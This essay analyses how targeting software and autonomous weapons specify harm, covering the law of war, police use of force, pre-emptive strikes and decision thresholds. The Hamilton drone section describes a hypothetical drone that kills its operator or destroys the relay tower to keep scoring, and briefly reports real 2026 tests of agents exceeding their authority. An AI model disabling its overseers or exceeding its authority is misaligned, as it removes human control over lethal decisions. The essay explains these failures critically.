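# Military and Police AI Designed to Cause Harm: Pre-emptive Strikes, Autonomous Targeting and Accountability

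## Autonomous weapons, targeting software and the law on using force

Armed forces and some police agencies use software to help choose whom or what to attack. A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or courses of action for a person to approve. Israel's Gospel and Lavender and the American Maven system have recommended targets in this way in recent wars. An autonomous weapon system, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets using sensor data without further human action. For decades, warships have carried autonomous guns that can fire on incoming missiles without an order for each shot.

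Nearly all the law that applies to these systems predates them. The UN Charter limits when one state may use force against another. International humanitarian law, or the law of war, limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight, whoever started it. Police work falls under human rights law, which is much stricter about killing, so a shooting that would be lawful in battle can be a crime when police do it.

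### One strike from start to finish

Suppose an army wants to destroy a mobile rocket launcher. Its people have to find the launcher, identify it, decide to attack it, attack it, and then assess what the attack did.

Military doctrine divides the process into smaller steps. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, describes NATO's version in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). Political guidance first determines which sets of targets forces may consider. Analysts then locate and characterise candidates, test the intelligence behind them and check that each one is a lawful target before it goes forward and is prioritised. Just before the strike, the crew must confirm that the object in front of them is the one that passed those checks. For unplanned targets, forces apply the same criteria in a faster sequence.

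Software is best suited to the finding stage. A program can search hours of drone video or radar data for vehicles of roughly the right size much faster than analysts can. To identify the launcher, the program compares sensor data with a target profile, a set of measurable features that the system treats as signs of a target, such as a shape, heat pattern, radar signature or speed. The program calculates how closely the data match the profile, and someone must decide beforehand how close the match has to be. Sari uses the example of an ice-cream van to show how identification can go wrong.

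The decision to attack is harder to hand over. Software can rank candidate targets, estimate the blast radius and suggest a munition, but the law requires the people who plan or order the attack to judge whether destroying a launcher is worth the harm to the family living beside it. The attack itself has long been partly automatic, since a guided missile steers itself to a target that a person chose. A program can then help assess the damage by comparing images from before and after the strike. A launcher wrongly reported as intact goes back on the target list, so a mistake in the assessment can lead to a second attack.

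Software can take part at every stage, and systems differ in how much they leave to people. The Harpy, made by the Israeli company IAI, is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive on. Its users can launch it without knowing where any target is. It searches for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, dives on a match, and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. Before launch, people class hostile radars as lawful targets, assemble the library and set the criteria for a match, but the weapon finds and selects the individual radar. Rafael's SPICE-250 bomb can go further, as Sari explains, because it matches camera images against learned representations of target types, using visual cues as proxies for the features that matter in law.

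### Autonomous weapon or decision support

Autonomous weapons and targeting software differ in whether a person chooses the specific target. The most widely used account of autonomous weapons is in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a mandate to promote the law of war. On that account, a person activates an autonomous weapon, and signals from its surroundings then trigger the strike. The user doesn't choose the specific target and probably won't know what it will be, or exactly when and where the strike will happen. A weapon isn't autonomous in this sense just because it navigates by itself or locks on to a target that a person has already picked, and neither is a program that only advises.

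An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence. A landmine meets the description, since pressure on its plate is sensor data and it has no operator at the moment it explodes. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, alongside the close-in guns that protect ships and the systems that shoot down projectiles aimed at tanks. Many military drones are not autonomous weapons, because a remote pilot chooses the target and fires.

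Discussions of human control distinguish between a person *in* the loop, who must approve each attack, and a person *on* the loop, who watches the system attack by itself and can stop it. If the person doesn't respond because they are tired, overloaded or cut off by jamming, the strike goes ahead only in the second case.

According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons in use today have a person on the loop, meaning a human operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene. The ICRC also reports that many are fixed in place and that armed forces use most of them only where civilians are absent or barriers keep them out, but it worries that these habits are loosening. United States policy does not require a person in the loop. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that this does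 not mean manual control of the weapon.

A decision-support system has a person in the loop by design. We therefore know who approved a strike, but very little about how well they checked it, because an officer counts as the person in the loop whether they have an hour to review the evidence or twenty seconds.

### Why states have no agreed definition

States still disagree on how to define autonomous weapons after more than a decade of talks, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Towards Multilateral Policy on AWS* (2025). The American definition, which Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes, covers a weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator, and is close to the ICRC's. But the Pentagon's directive does not apply to mines, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment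 of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported, so the two definitions cover different weapons despite their similar wording. France has taken a much narrower view, reserving the term for weapons that can change their own rules of engagement, a definition that hardly any weapon in service would meet.

A government that defines "autonomous weapon" narrowly can support a ban without giving up any weapons it owns. A broad definition covers ship defences that navies have relied on for decades and do not intend to scrap.

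The closest thing to a common text comes from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which meets under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). A December 2025 draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), described LAWS as a combination of weapons and components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. The group had dropped "identify" in May 2025 and put it back in December. It adopted a report with a revised description by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

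The chair also put on record how to read the text. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he called it "a working characterization" that depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He said a weapon chooses its own targets if the people carrying out an attack name only a class, such as tanks, and the weapon finds which tanks to attack, but not if they have already picked out a particular enemy formation. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the wording is descriptive and leaves later positions open. The Turkish outlet Anews reported that the review conference, in November 2026, gave the experts two more years and left open whether any rules will be binding.

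### Three duties in war

The law of war applies to every weapon, autonomous or not, and three of its duties come up throughout the debate.

Distinction means that an attacker may target only fighters and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to its ordinary route. An attacker who hits it after that has hit a civilian object, even though the bus looks the same as it did when it carried soldiers. A warship or a military radar is a military objective by its nature and stays one, which is why the ICRC wants to confine autonomous weapons to targets of that sort. People are the hardest case, because a fighter who is wounded or surrenders gains protection immediately.

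Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. An army that flattens an occupied block of flats to kill one sentry on the roof breaks this rule, even though the sentry is a lawful target. The rule does not specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify.

The duty of precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to spare civilians, including checking that the target is what they think it is. If a drone is overhead and there is time to look again at a suspected rocket launcher, the commander has to do so before attacking.

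Autonomous weapons make all three duties harder to meet because the weapon picks its target between activation and strike. The user therefore has no specific target to check before launch, as they would if a person had picked it. The ICRC addresses this by treating each strike as an attack that began at activation, so users must satisfy themselves beforehand that every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. They can only do that if the limits on targets, area and duration are tight.

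Sari argues in the Lieber Institute article that this is incomplete. Verifying a target involves gathering information, judging how reliable it is, classifying the object under the law, and confirming that this particular object is the one about to be hit. Nobody can do the last of these before the weapon has sensed something. If the law reserved every such determination to human beings, he says, all autonomous weapons would be unlawful, which even the ICRC does not claim. He sees three ways to design a weapon to deal with this. It can hand control back to a person, but that sacrifices the speed it was built for. It can make the legal assessments itself, though it is widely agreed that current systems cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Or it can break off the attack whenever civilians or civilian objects would be at risk, which makes it less useful but allows it to be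 used lawfully in more situations.

His objection is strong, but its practical importance depends on the target. The two accounts lead to much the same conduct for a Harpy searching for air-defence radars in an empty desert, since a hostile radar will still be a lawful target an hour after launch. They lead to different conduct when the targets are buses, houses or people.

### The police standard

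Unlike soldiers in war, police officers may not attack people for belonging to an enemy side. The standard for police is usually taken from the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), which a UN congress on crime adopted in Havana as guidance for member states, not as a treaty. Principle 9 allows officers to use firearms against people only to defend themselves or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life, or to arrest a person who presents such a danger and resists, or stop that person escaping. In each case, milder means must be insufficient. Intentional killing must meet a stricter test and is allowed only "when strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Under Principle 10, officers must also identify themselves and give a clear warning.

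In an armed conflict, the enemy may lawfully bomb a soldier asleep in a barracks because he is a combatant. No status makes a person a lawful target for police, who may shoot only in response to what the person is doing at that moment, and only if nothing less would stop it.

Target profiles are much less suited to police work than to war. A profile describes a category, and although a category such as "hostile radar" can in principle match one in the law of war, there is no category of people whom police may shoot on sight. The ICRC therefore thinks that using autonomous weapons against people in law enforcement would likely be incompatible with human rights law, which permits force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Soldiers doing police work must meet the same standard.

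### Striking first

The duties above apply once fighting has begun. The UN Charter of 1945 governs whether a state may begin it. Article 2(4) forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. This rule has two accepted exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A state that relies on Article 51 must report to the Council immediately and may defend itself until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace.

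The difficult case is a state that expects an attack but has not yet suffered one. A state strikes pre-emptively when it believes an enemy attack is imminent, and preventively when it wants to remove a threat that may arise later. Politicians use the words loosely, and "pre-emptive" sounds better, so the label does not reliably show which kind of strike it was.

The classic test of imminence comes from a dispute over a British attack on an American steamboat, the *Caroline*. In December 1837 the boat was supplying rebels against British rule in Canada. A British force crossed the Niagara River at night, seized the boat at its mooring in New York State, set it on fire and sent it towards the falls. At least one American died. Britain claimed self-defence, and Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, replied in 1841 that it would have to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving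 no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that even then its force must not have been unreasonable or excessive.

Lawyers disagree about how much of the older customary right of self-defence survived the UN Charter. On the strict reading, the words "if an armed attack occurs" require a state to wait for the attack, or at least for its launch. On the wider reading, the word "inherent" preserved the customary right, including the right to act against an imminent attack. The International Court of Justice expressly left the point open in its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua v. United States. In 2004 a panel of senior figures appointed by the UN Secretary-General adopted the wider reading for imminent attacks, provided that nothing else would avert them and the response was proportionate. The panel said that a state facing a more distant threat should take its evidence to the Security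 Council.

Prevention has much less support in law. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, arguing that the reactor would one day be used to make nuclear weapons, the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. The United States argued in its 2002 National Security Strategy that the definition of imminence has to adapt to enemies who can strike without visible preparation. The problem is real, because terrorists can attack without first massing forces on a border. But if "imminent" covers any serious danger whose timing is unknown, it no longer separates pre-emption from prevention.

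Likelihood and imminence are also different, and forecasting software makes them easy to confuse. A program might estimate a 90 per cent chance that a rival will attack within five years. Under the *Caroline* test, that forecast would not justify a strike today, because five years leaves plenty of time to deliberate and try other means. A much lower probability of attack from missiles being fuelled now comes closer to what Webster described, although neither his test nor the Charter sets a numerical threshold.

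Some first shots do not raise the issue of pre-emptive force. A ship's gun that destroys a missile in flight is responding to an attack already under way. Armies already at war may lawfully launch surprise attacks on each other, and whether a given strike is lawful depends only on the law of war.

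## How harm is specified in a targeting system

An officer can tell a patrol to look for rocket launchers and rely on the soldiers to know what a launcher is and when to leave one alone. For a program, people have to specify all of this in measurable terms. They do so in four places: the target profile, which describes what counts as a target; the score threshold, which sets how good a match has to be; the accepted level of civilian harm; and the objective, the quantity the software maximises when choosing between actions. A mistake in any of them can lead to an unlawful strike even if every part of the system works as designed.

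### What the profile matches

A landmine has about the simplest profile possible. *Target profiles* (2019), a paper by Article 36, a British group that scrutinises new weapons, gives the example of a typical anti-personnel mine that explodes under any weight above 10 kilograms. The mine is intended for enemy soldiers, but farmers, children and cows are also heavy enough to set it off. An anti-vehicle mine that needs 150 kilograms has a narrower profile, which excludes most people but still includes school buses.

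Richard Moyes describes two overlapping sets of things, those the designers mean to hit and those that match the weapon's target profile. The overlap can be close. A weapon tuned to the recorded sounds of individual enemy ships will rarely react to anything else, but one that reacts to the heat of vehicle engines will respond to civilian cars as well as tanks. If designers narrow the profile, the weapon will miss some tanks whose heat pattern differs slightly from what they expected. If they leave it broad, the commander has to make sure that no civilian vehicle enters the area while the weapon is active, which gets harder over time because more things pass its sensors. The ICRC gives the example of a profile for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, which will also match similar trucks carrying civilians away from the fighting.

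Profiles of people are also limited because the fact that makes someone a lawful target may not be visible. The ICRC describes a civilian stealing weapons from a military base. If he is stealing for personal gain, he remains protected. If he is doing it to help the enemy, soldiers may lawfully attack him while he does it. Both thefts would look the same on camera, and better sensors couldn't show his motive. The ICRC also worries that a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender could look, in sensor data, like one about to shoulder it, though better sensors might solve that problem.

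Machine learning makes it harder to know what a profile contains. Developers show a program many images of a target type, and the program extracts whatever patterns separate those images from the rest, so nobody writes down a criterion such as "heavier than 150 kilograms". Moyes points out that the resulting false positives (things wrongly classed as targets) may look nothing like the target to a person. A commander therefore can't guess what else will match and has to rely on the testers to have found out. Testing the system only on armoured vehicles shows how often it recognises them, but not how often it wrongly classes buses as targets.

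One suggested remedy is a second profile for things the weapon must not hit, so that it holds fire when it detects, say, a red cross. Moyes objects that this reverses the presumption in the law of war. Attackers must presume that a person is a civilian when in doubt, whereas a no-strike profile protects only those who display something the sensor can recognise. He also fears for the emblem itself once people know that painting a red cross on a roof will stop certain weapons. I think the remedy is still useful as an extra check on a target that people have already verified, but not as a substitute for that verification.

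### When a match is good enough

The law does not specify how high a score must be before a system treats an object as a target. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) observes that legal discussions tend to treat the required certainty as a fixed threshold. A simple decision rule shows why no single threshold would suit every attack.

Let *q* be the probability that the target is genuine, *V* the value of a correct hit and *C* the cost of a wrong one. An attack gains *V* with probability *q* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *q*, so its expected value is

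*qV* − (1 − *q*)*C*

If holding fire is worth zero, attack pays when this expression is positive, which means when

*q* > *C* / (*V* + *C*)

If a wrong hit is nine times as bad as a correct hit is good, then *C* = 9*V* and the threshold is 9*V*/10*V*, or 0.9. If the two matter equally, the threshold drops to 0.5. If the designers leave *C* out, it drops to zero, and every strike with any chance of hitting a genuine target looks optimal. This happens whenever the software counts correct hits but not wrong ones, even if nobody decided that civilian lives are worthless.

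The threshold also falls if planners raise *V*. Suppose they give the death of a senior commander 99 times the weight of a wrong hit. The rule then recommends an attack whenever there is more than a 1 per cent chance that the man in the car is the commander. Attacking on so small a chance would violate the law of war, because distinction requires the attacker to verify the target however valuable it is. The formula describes what a maximising program would do with the numbers people give it, and a lawful system needs a minimum level of certainty that no value of *V* can lower.

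Holding fire is not always worth zero, either. If a genuine launcher that escapes will do damage worth *M*, the threshold becomes *C* / (*V* + *M* + *C*). With *C* = 9*V*, it is 0.9 if escape costs nothing and 0.5 if *M* = 8*V*. Fear of what a target might do therefore lowers the standard of proof. (This applies to a single attack within a war; the decision to start one also depends on what the enemy expects.)

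Attackers can often look again before deciding whether to strike. Suppose *q* = 0.95 and *C* = 9*V*. The probability is above the threshold, and attacking at once has an expected value of 0.95*V* − 0.45*V*, or 0.5*V*. If a second look would establish whether the target was genuine, and the target would still be there afterwards, checking first would raise the expected value to 0.95*V*, because the attacker would strike only a genuine target. The check therefore adds 0.45*V*. A program that compares only "attack" with "don't attack" can recommend a strike that should be delayed, and the duty of precaution requires the delay if it is feasible. If *C* is left out, the check adds no value, because mistaken strikes carry no penalty.

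### Why a small error rate can produce a bad list

All this assumes that *q* is a real probability. When a recognition program gives matches a score of 0.9, the share that are genuine depends on how common genuine targets are among everything the program examines, so it need not be nine in ten.

Suppose a program screens 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 (2 per cent) are fighters. The operators can choose a loose or a strict setting.

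| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fighters flagged | 90% | 60% |
| Share of others flagged | 5% | 0.5% |
| Fighters flagged | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| Others flagged | 4,900 | 490 |
| Fighters missed | 200 | 800 |
| Fighters as a share of the list | 27% | 71% |

Almost three-quarters of the people flagged by the loose setting are not fighters, even though it finds nine fighters in ten and classifies about 95 per cent of the population correctly. It wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 98,000 non-fighters, or 4,900 people, and correctly flags 90 per cent of the 2,000 fighters, or 1,800 people. The same program's "error rate" can therefore be 5 per cent, as a share of all non-fighters, or 73 per cent, as a share of the people flagged. Any quoted error rate, including the one reported for Israel's Lavender, is hard to interpret without knowing which share it measures.

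Neither list meets the 0.9 threshold on average. To reach it while finding 1,200 fighters, the program could flag at most 133 civilians, a false-positive rate of about 0.14 per cent. When a commander asks for a longer list, loosening the setting adds people who are far less likely to be fighters than the averages suggest. If the loose list contains everyone on the strict one, the change adds 600 fighters and 4,410 civilians, so only 12 per cent of the people added are fighters.

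The same program would do well at a front-line position. If 80 per cent of 10,000 people there were fighters, the loose setting would flag 7,200 fighters and 100 others. Test results from such a position are therefore weak evidence of how reliable the program will be in a city. An officer in the city who sees only a name and a high score can't tell whether the list is mostly right or mostly wrong.

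### The number of civilians an attack may kill

Even a correctly identified target may have civilians nearby. During the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, the American military used a non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV), the number of civilian casualties an operation could cause before it needed approval from senior leaders, according to BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*. Planners estimated how many people were inside the expected blast radius, according to an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2017), and the limit varied between regions for political reasons. In Afghanistan it was zero, because civilian deaths harmed relations with the Afghan government. The Pentagon removed the NCV from its doctrine in 2018, Defense Daily reported, and officials later discussed whether to bring back the NCV or something like it.

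An NCV is easy to program, but it covers only the expected civilian harm, while the proportionality rule compares that harm with the military advantage of the particular attack. With a cut-off of ten, a strike expected to kill nine civilians in order to kill one sentry needs no senior approval, although it would almost certainly be unlawful. A general would have to approve a strike expected to destroy a headquarters and kill eleven civilians, even though it might be lawful. The cut-off is meant only to determine who has to approve an attack, so software that treats every strike below it as permitted is misusing it to decide whether to attack.

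A cut-off based on expected deaths can allow a strike that might kill far more people than the cut-off. If a house has a 10 per cent chance of sheltering 30 people and is otherwise empty, the expected number of deaths is three. That passes a cut-off of five, although the strike will kill either nobody or 30 people. A cut-off for each strike also doesn't limit the total. A hundred strikes with an expected toll of four civilians each would all pass, and together they would be expected to kill 400.

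Estimates of harm improve only if someone finds out what earlier strikes did. The BuzzFeed News article concerned a strike at Hatra in Iraq that violated an NCV of zero. When the coalition acknowledged the strike, it was only its second official admission of civilian deaths in 15 months of bombing. BuzzFeed News's own investigation had found a much higher number. Anyone who estimated *C* from the official record would have concluded that mistakes were extremely rare.

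### Arkin's ethical governor

A designer who doubts that the system's calculations are enough can add a layer that can block an attack. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed the best-known version, which he called an "ethical governor" after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. Arkin's governor sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the part that would carry it out.

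Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) describes the governor as working in two steps. The first is a set of yes-or-no questions. The governor blocks any attack that would break a prohibition taken from the law of war or the rules of engagement, and it allows other attacks only if the robot's orders require it to hit that target. In the second step, the software assesses proportionality by estimating the harm from different ways of carrying out the attack and looking for the one that does the least damage to civilians and civilian buildings.

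Arkin and his colleagues built a prototype and ran it in simulation. In one run, a drone found enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a protected cultural site. In another, the drone found an enemy convoy between a hospital and an apartment building, with a taxi close by. The governor rejected the options that would have damaged either building and allowed one that might kill the people in the taxi. A table supplied by the designers permitted this option. It graded the military importance of targets from one to five and set how much collateral damage was acceptable for each grade, from none at the lowest to "high" at the highest.

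These runs show that the logic can veto an attack, but not that it would veto the right ones in a war, because the designers made up the numbers and assumed that the robot could identify objects correctly. If an aid convoy is misidentified as an enemy convoy, the governor will correctly apply the rules for enemy convoys and let the attack go ahead. Arkin accepted that it was too early to know whether his approach would work, and he told the science writer Paul Hyman that he didn't know whether the Defense Department would use it.

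The main objection to the table comes from Human Rights Watch, which argues that proportionality depends on context and on value judgements that no algorithm can capture. It imagines an autonomous aircraft that has found an enemy leader in a city, where cars come and go and a school bus might turn into the street. The military advantage of killing a leader varies from one leader to another and can change during the war. After an attack, courts judge the person's decision by asking what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected, but this standard doesn't provide a formula for making the decision.

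In an example from the ICRC, an army that attacks several radars as part of a single operation against an air-defence system may consider the advantage of the whole operation when judging each strike. The same radar, hit on its own a month later, might offer much less advantage, so a fixed grade of "three" for radars can't be right both times. Someone could change the grade before each mission, but that person would then be making the proportionality judgement, and doing so before anyone knows who will be near the radar when the strike comes.

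I think the objection succeeds against a fixed table, but it is less clear whether it rules out every possible machine. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023) challenges the claim that machines can never comply with the law of war because they lack human understanding. Human commanders have no formula for proportionality either, and they disagree with one another. One could test a program by comparing its answers with those of experienced commanders on the same cases, which Arkin's demonstrations did not do.

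The two steps should therefore be judged differently. Software can apply a ban on hitting marked hospitals, provided the map is right. If the governor only blocks attacks that would otherwise have gone ahead, its mistakes may lose military opportunities but cause no additional civilian deaths. That stops being true once commanders treat the absence of a block as permission and launch attacks they would previously have checked themselves.

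### Colonel Hamilton's drone

The objective matters most when software plans a series of actions, because it then governs choices that nobody listed in advance. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a drone that had learned to attack its own side. In his account, the Air Force was training the drone in simulation to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator giving the final yes or no. Even when the operator said no, the drone "got its points by killing that threat", as Verdict quoted him, so it killed the operator. Aviacionline reported that, in Hamilton's story, the trainers then taught the drone not to kill the operator, and it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using to stop it.

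The story spread worldwide, and the Air Force denied it. Its spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, told reporters that the service "has not conducted any such AI-drone simulations", according to Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation*. Hamilton then said that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. But he still said the outcome was plausible without a test. "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to", he said in a statement that Gizmodo published.

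There was no drone, so the story is not evidence of how any real weapon behaves, but its reasoning can be checked with arithmetic. If ten missile sites are worth one point each and the operator forbids attacks on three of them, a drone that obeys scores seven, while a drone that first gets rid of the operator scores ten. The operator may have had excellent reasons for refusing, such as a school beside a site, but the score has no term for them. This is the attack rule with *C* left out again, except that the omission now also makes the operator, who supplies the missing term, an obstacle to a higher score.

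Adding a penalty for each bad outcome doesn't remove the problem. If killing the operator carries a five-point penalty, a drone that does so ends up with five points, fewer than the seven it would get by obeying. Destroying the tower carries no penalty, so it still yields ten. The designers can penalise that too, but the drone can still gain the extra three points through any method they haven't thought of. A system has to be able to find such a method, which a simple guided missile can't do, so the fault becomes more dangerous as planning software improves.

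Tests of real software have since shown that the worry goes beyond thought experiments. In 2026, AI developers and outside evaluators reported that, in tests, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) had exceeded the authority people gave them. The agents were doing computer tasks, and the causes varied, but the reports support the general point that a system can pursue a measured result past limits its designers intended but failed to enforce.

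A better objective for Hamilton's drone would give points only for strikes the operator has approved. Killing the operator or cutting the radio link would then bring the score to zero, so the drone would gain by protecting both. But it would also gain from anything that made the operator approve more strikes, including a picture of the target that left out a nearby school.

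## Theory: when striking first looks like the best choice

The attack rule in the previous section applies to a target that is either genuine or not. A rival state is a harder case because it is also deciding whether to attack, and its decision depends on what it expects its opponent to do. Two governments that both want peace can go to war because each thinks the other is about to attack.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether fears of being attacked first could reinforce each other even between rational opponents. The paper became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued in 1980). In its opening example, a householder takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about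 to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same. The danger depends on shooting first being an advantage. If both men were sure of living long enough to fire back, neither would gain by shooting first.

### The first-strike threshold

In the simplest model, a state suffers no damage if peace holds. If it strikes first, it suffers damage *a* in the war that follows, and if the enemy strikes first, the state suffers greater damage, *b*. The difference, *b* − *a*, is the first-strike advantage. The state's leaders estimate a probability *p* that the enemy will attack if they wait.

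Waiting costs *b* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is *pb*. Striking costs *a* for certain. Striking is therefore cheaper when *pb* > *a*, which means when

*p* > *a* / *b*

Suppose *b* = 100. Leaders who minimise their expected losses will strike once they put the chance of an enemy attack above 0.6 if *a* = 60, or above 0.2 if *a* = 20. A new missile that destroys more of the enemy's forces on the ground could reduce *a* from 60 to 20. Leaders who put the risk of attack at 0.3 would then switch from waiting to striking, even if the enemy's intentions had not changed.

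If a state strikes at the threshold of a 20 per cent chance of attack, there is an 80 per cent chance that the enemy would not have attacked. The model also has no test of imminence, so its case for striking applies equally to preventive and pre-emptive strikes.

### How fear spreads, and when it stops

Schelling tried to build a model in which any small suspicion grows until somebody attacks, and found that this doesn't happen between cool-headed opponents who both know the basic risks. In the process he tried to model, one side puts its bombers on alert, and the other sees this, raises its estimate of *p* and puts its own bombers on alert, which makes the first side more suspicious in turn.

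In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and suffering a surprise attack −0.5. Each side also has a known chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or accident. If that chance is 20 per cent for both, holding back is worth 0.64 on average and attacking an enemy that intends to hold back is worth 0.4, so both hold back. If the chance is 80 per cent for both, holding back is worth only 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack. The threshold is 50 per cent. If both sides are below it, each can work out that the other will choose to hold back, so fear adds nothing to the basic risk of an irrational or accidental attack. If even one side is above it, both attack.

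A spiral does appear if fear makes people more likely to attack without deciding to, as when a frightened householder's finger tightens on the trigger. Suppose each side starts with a 5 per cent chance of attacking by mistake and adds half a percentage point for every point of danger it sees in the other. Both risks rise to 7.5 per cent, then 8.75, and eventually settle at 10. If each side adds 0.8 of a point instead, the risks rise to 9 per cent, then 12.2, and eventually settle at 25. In general, if each side starts with a risk *u* and adds *k* points for every point of danger it sees, the risk settles at *u* / (1 − *k*), provided *k* is less than 1. If *k* is 1 or more, the risk keeps climbing until somebody attacks.

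Even a spiral that would have stopped can end in war if it first passes the threshold *a* / *b*. Neither spiral reaches a threshold of 0.6, but the one heading for 25 per cent passes a threshold of 0.2. Leaders who had previously risked attacking only by accident then attack deliberately.

Schelling's condition for stability is that the two sides' responses, multiplied together, come to less than one, so one side can be more nervous than the other. Suppose a nervous state raises its chance of attacking by 1.5 points for every point of danger from its rival, and a calmer rival raises its own by 0.5. The product is 0.75, and their chances of attacking settle at 50 and 30 per cent respectively. If the calmer state cuts its response to 0.2, they settle at about 18 and 9 per cent. A government can therefore make an attack by its rival much less likely by reacting less to the rival's alarms.

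Warning systems can produce the same spiral even when nobody is nervous. In Schelling's example, a crew can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane, and with given equipment, making one mistake rarer makes the other more common. Leaders who fear an attack will sensibly accept weaker evidence that one has begun. That makes them more likely to launch by mistake, which gives the other side good reason to accept weaker evidence too.

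Both sides would be safer if they agreed on less sensitive settings, but Schelling saw that neither could check whether the other had kept the agreement. The setting consists largely of how people will interpret evidence in a future emergency, which inspectors can't observe. Software doesn't make the problem easier, because a government could change a score threshold minutes after the inspectors left.

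### What an alarm means

Leaders rarely see an attack directly. They see an alarm and have to work out *p* from it. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack during any one watch. The warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of watches without one. Over a million watches, the numbers would be:

| | Attack under way | No attack |
|---|---|---|
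| Watches | 100 | 999,900 |
| Alarms | 99 | 9,999 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, so an alarm means about a 1 per cent chance of attack. The list of suspected fighters in the previous section contained many civilians because fighters are rare. Attacks are much rarer still, so a larger share of the alarms are false.

At 1 per cent, the model recommends waiting under either threshold. But if the programmers enter the 99 per cent detection rate as *p*, the system will recommend a strike at every alarm and be wrong about 99 times in 100. The correct value for *p* is the probability of an attack given an alarm, not the detection rate, which is the probability of an alarm given an attack.

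A single alarm would justify a strike at the 0.2 threshold only if the system raised false alarms in no more than about 1 in 2,500 peaceful watches, or about 1 in 15,000 at the 0.6 threshold. A second alarm from an independent system of the same quality would raise the probability of attack to about 50 per cent, which is enough for the lower threshold but not the higher one. But two programs trained on the same data are unlikely to be independent, and the same thing may cause both to make an error at once. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that developers would have to train such programs on simulated attacks because there is no large record of real ones. The 99 per cent figure would then measure how well the system detects simulated attacks.

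In a crisis, when an attack already seems more likely, the same alarm leads to a higher estimate of the danger. If the estimated chance of attack was 1 per cent before the alarm, it rises to 50 per cent after it. A higher starting estimate is reasonable if the rival has become more dangerous. But if it has risen only because each side has been reacting to the other's alerts, a false alarm could turn a groundless fear into a decision to strike.

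Small risks also accumulate. Suppose officers check every alarm and catch nearly all the mistakes, leaving a 0.1 per cent chance that any one alarm leads to a wrongful strike. Over 1,000 independent alarms, the chance of no wrongful strikes is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent.

How soon that matters depends on how many systems are running. One system that makes a single assessment a day, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, would take about 270 years to raise 1,000 alarms, but a hundred such systems would take less than three. The calculation therefore matters most for systems that armed forces deploy in large numbers, such as automated border or ship defences. It also holds only if the risk stays constant, which is doubtful. Engineers may reduce the risk by fixing a fault after a near miss, while a crisis raises it because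 officers are already inclined to believe an alarm.

### Why the two sides can't simply make a deal

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asked what stops rational governments from reaching it. One of his answers is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them would gain by breaking it.

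He illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to keep the peace. Repeated dealings don't help, because a man shot in the back can't punish the shooter later. In the threshold model, *a* is negative here, meaning that striking first is better than peace, so a gunslinger would shoot even if he knew the other man was harmless.

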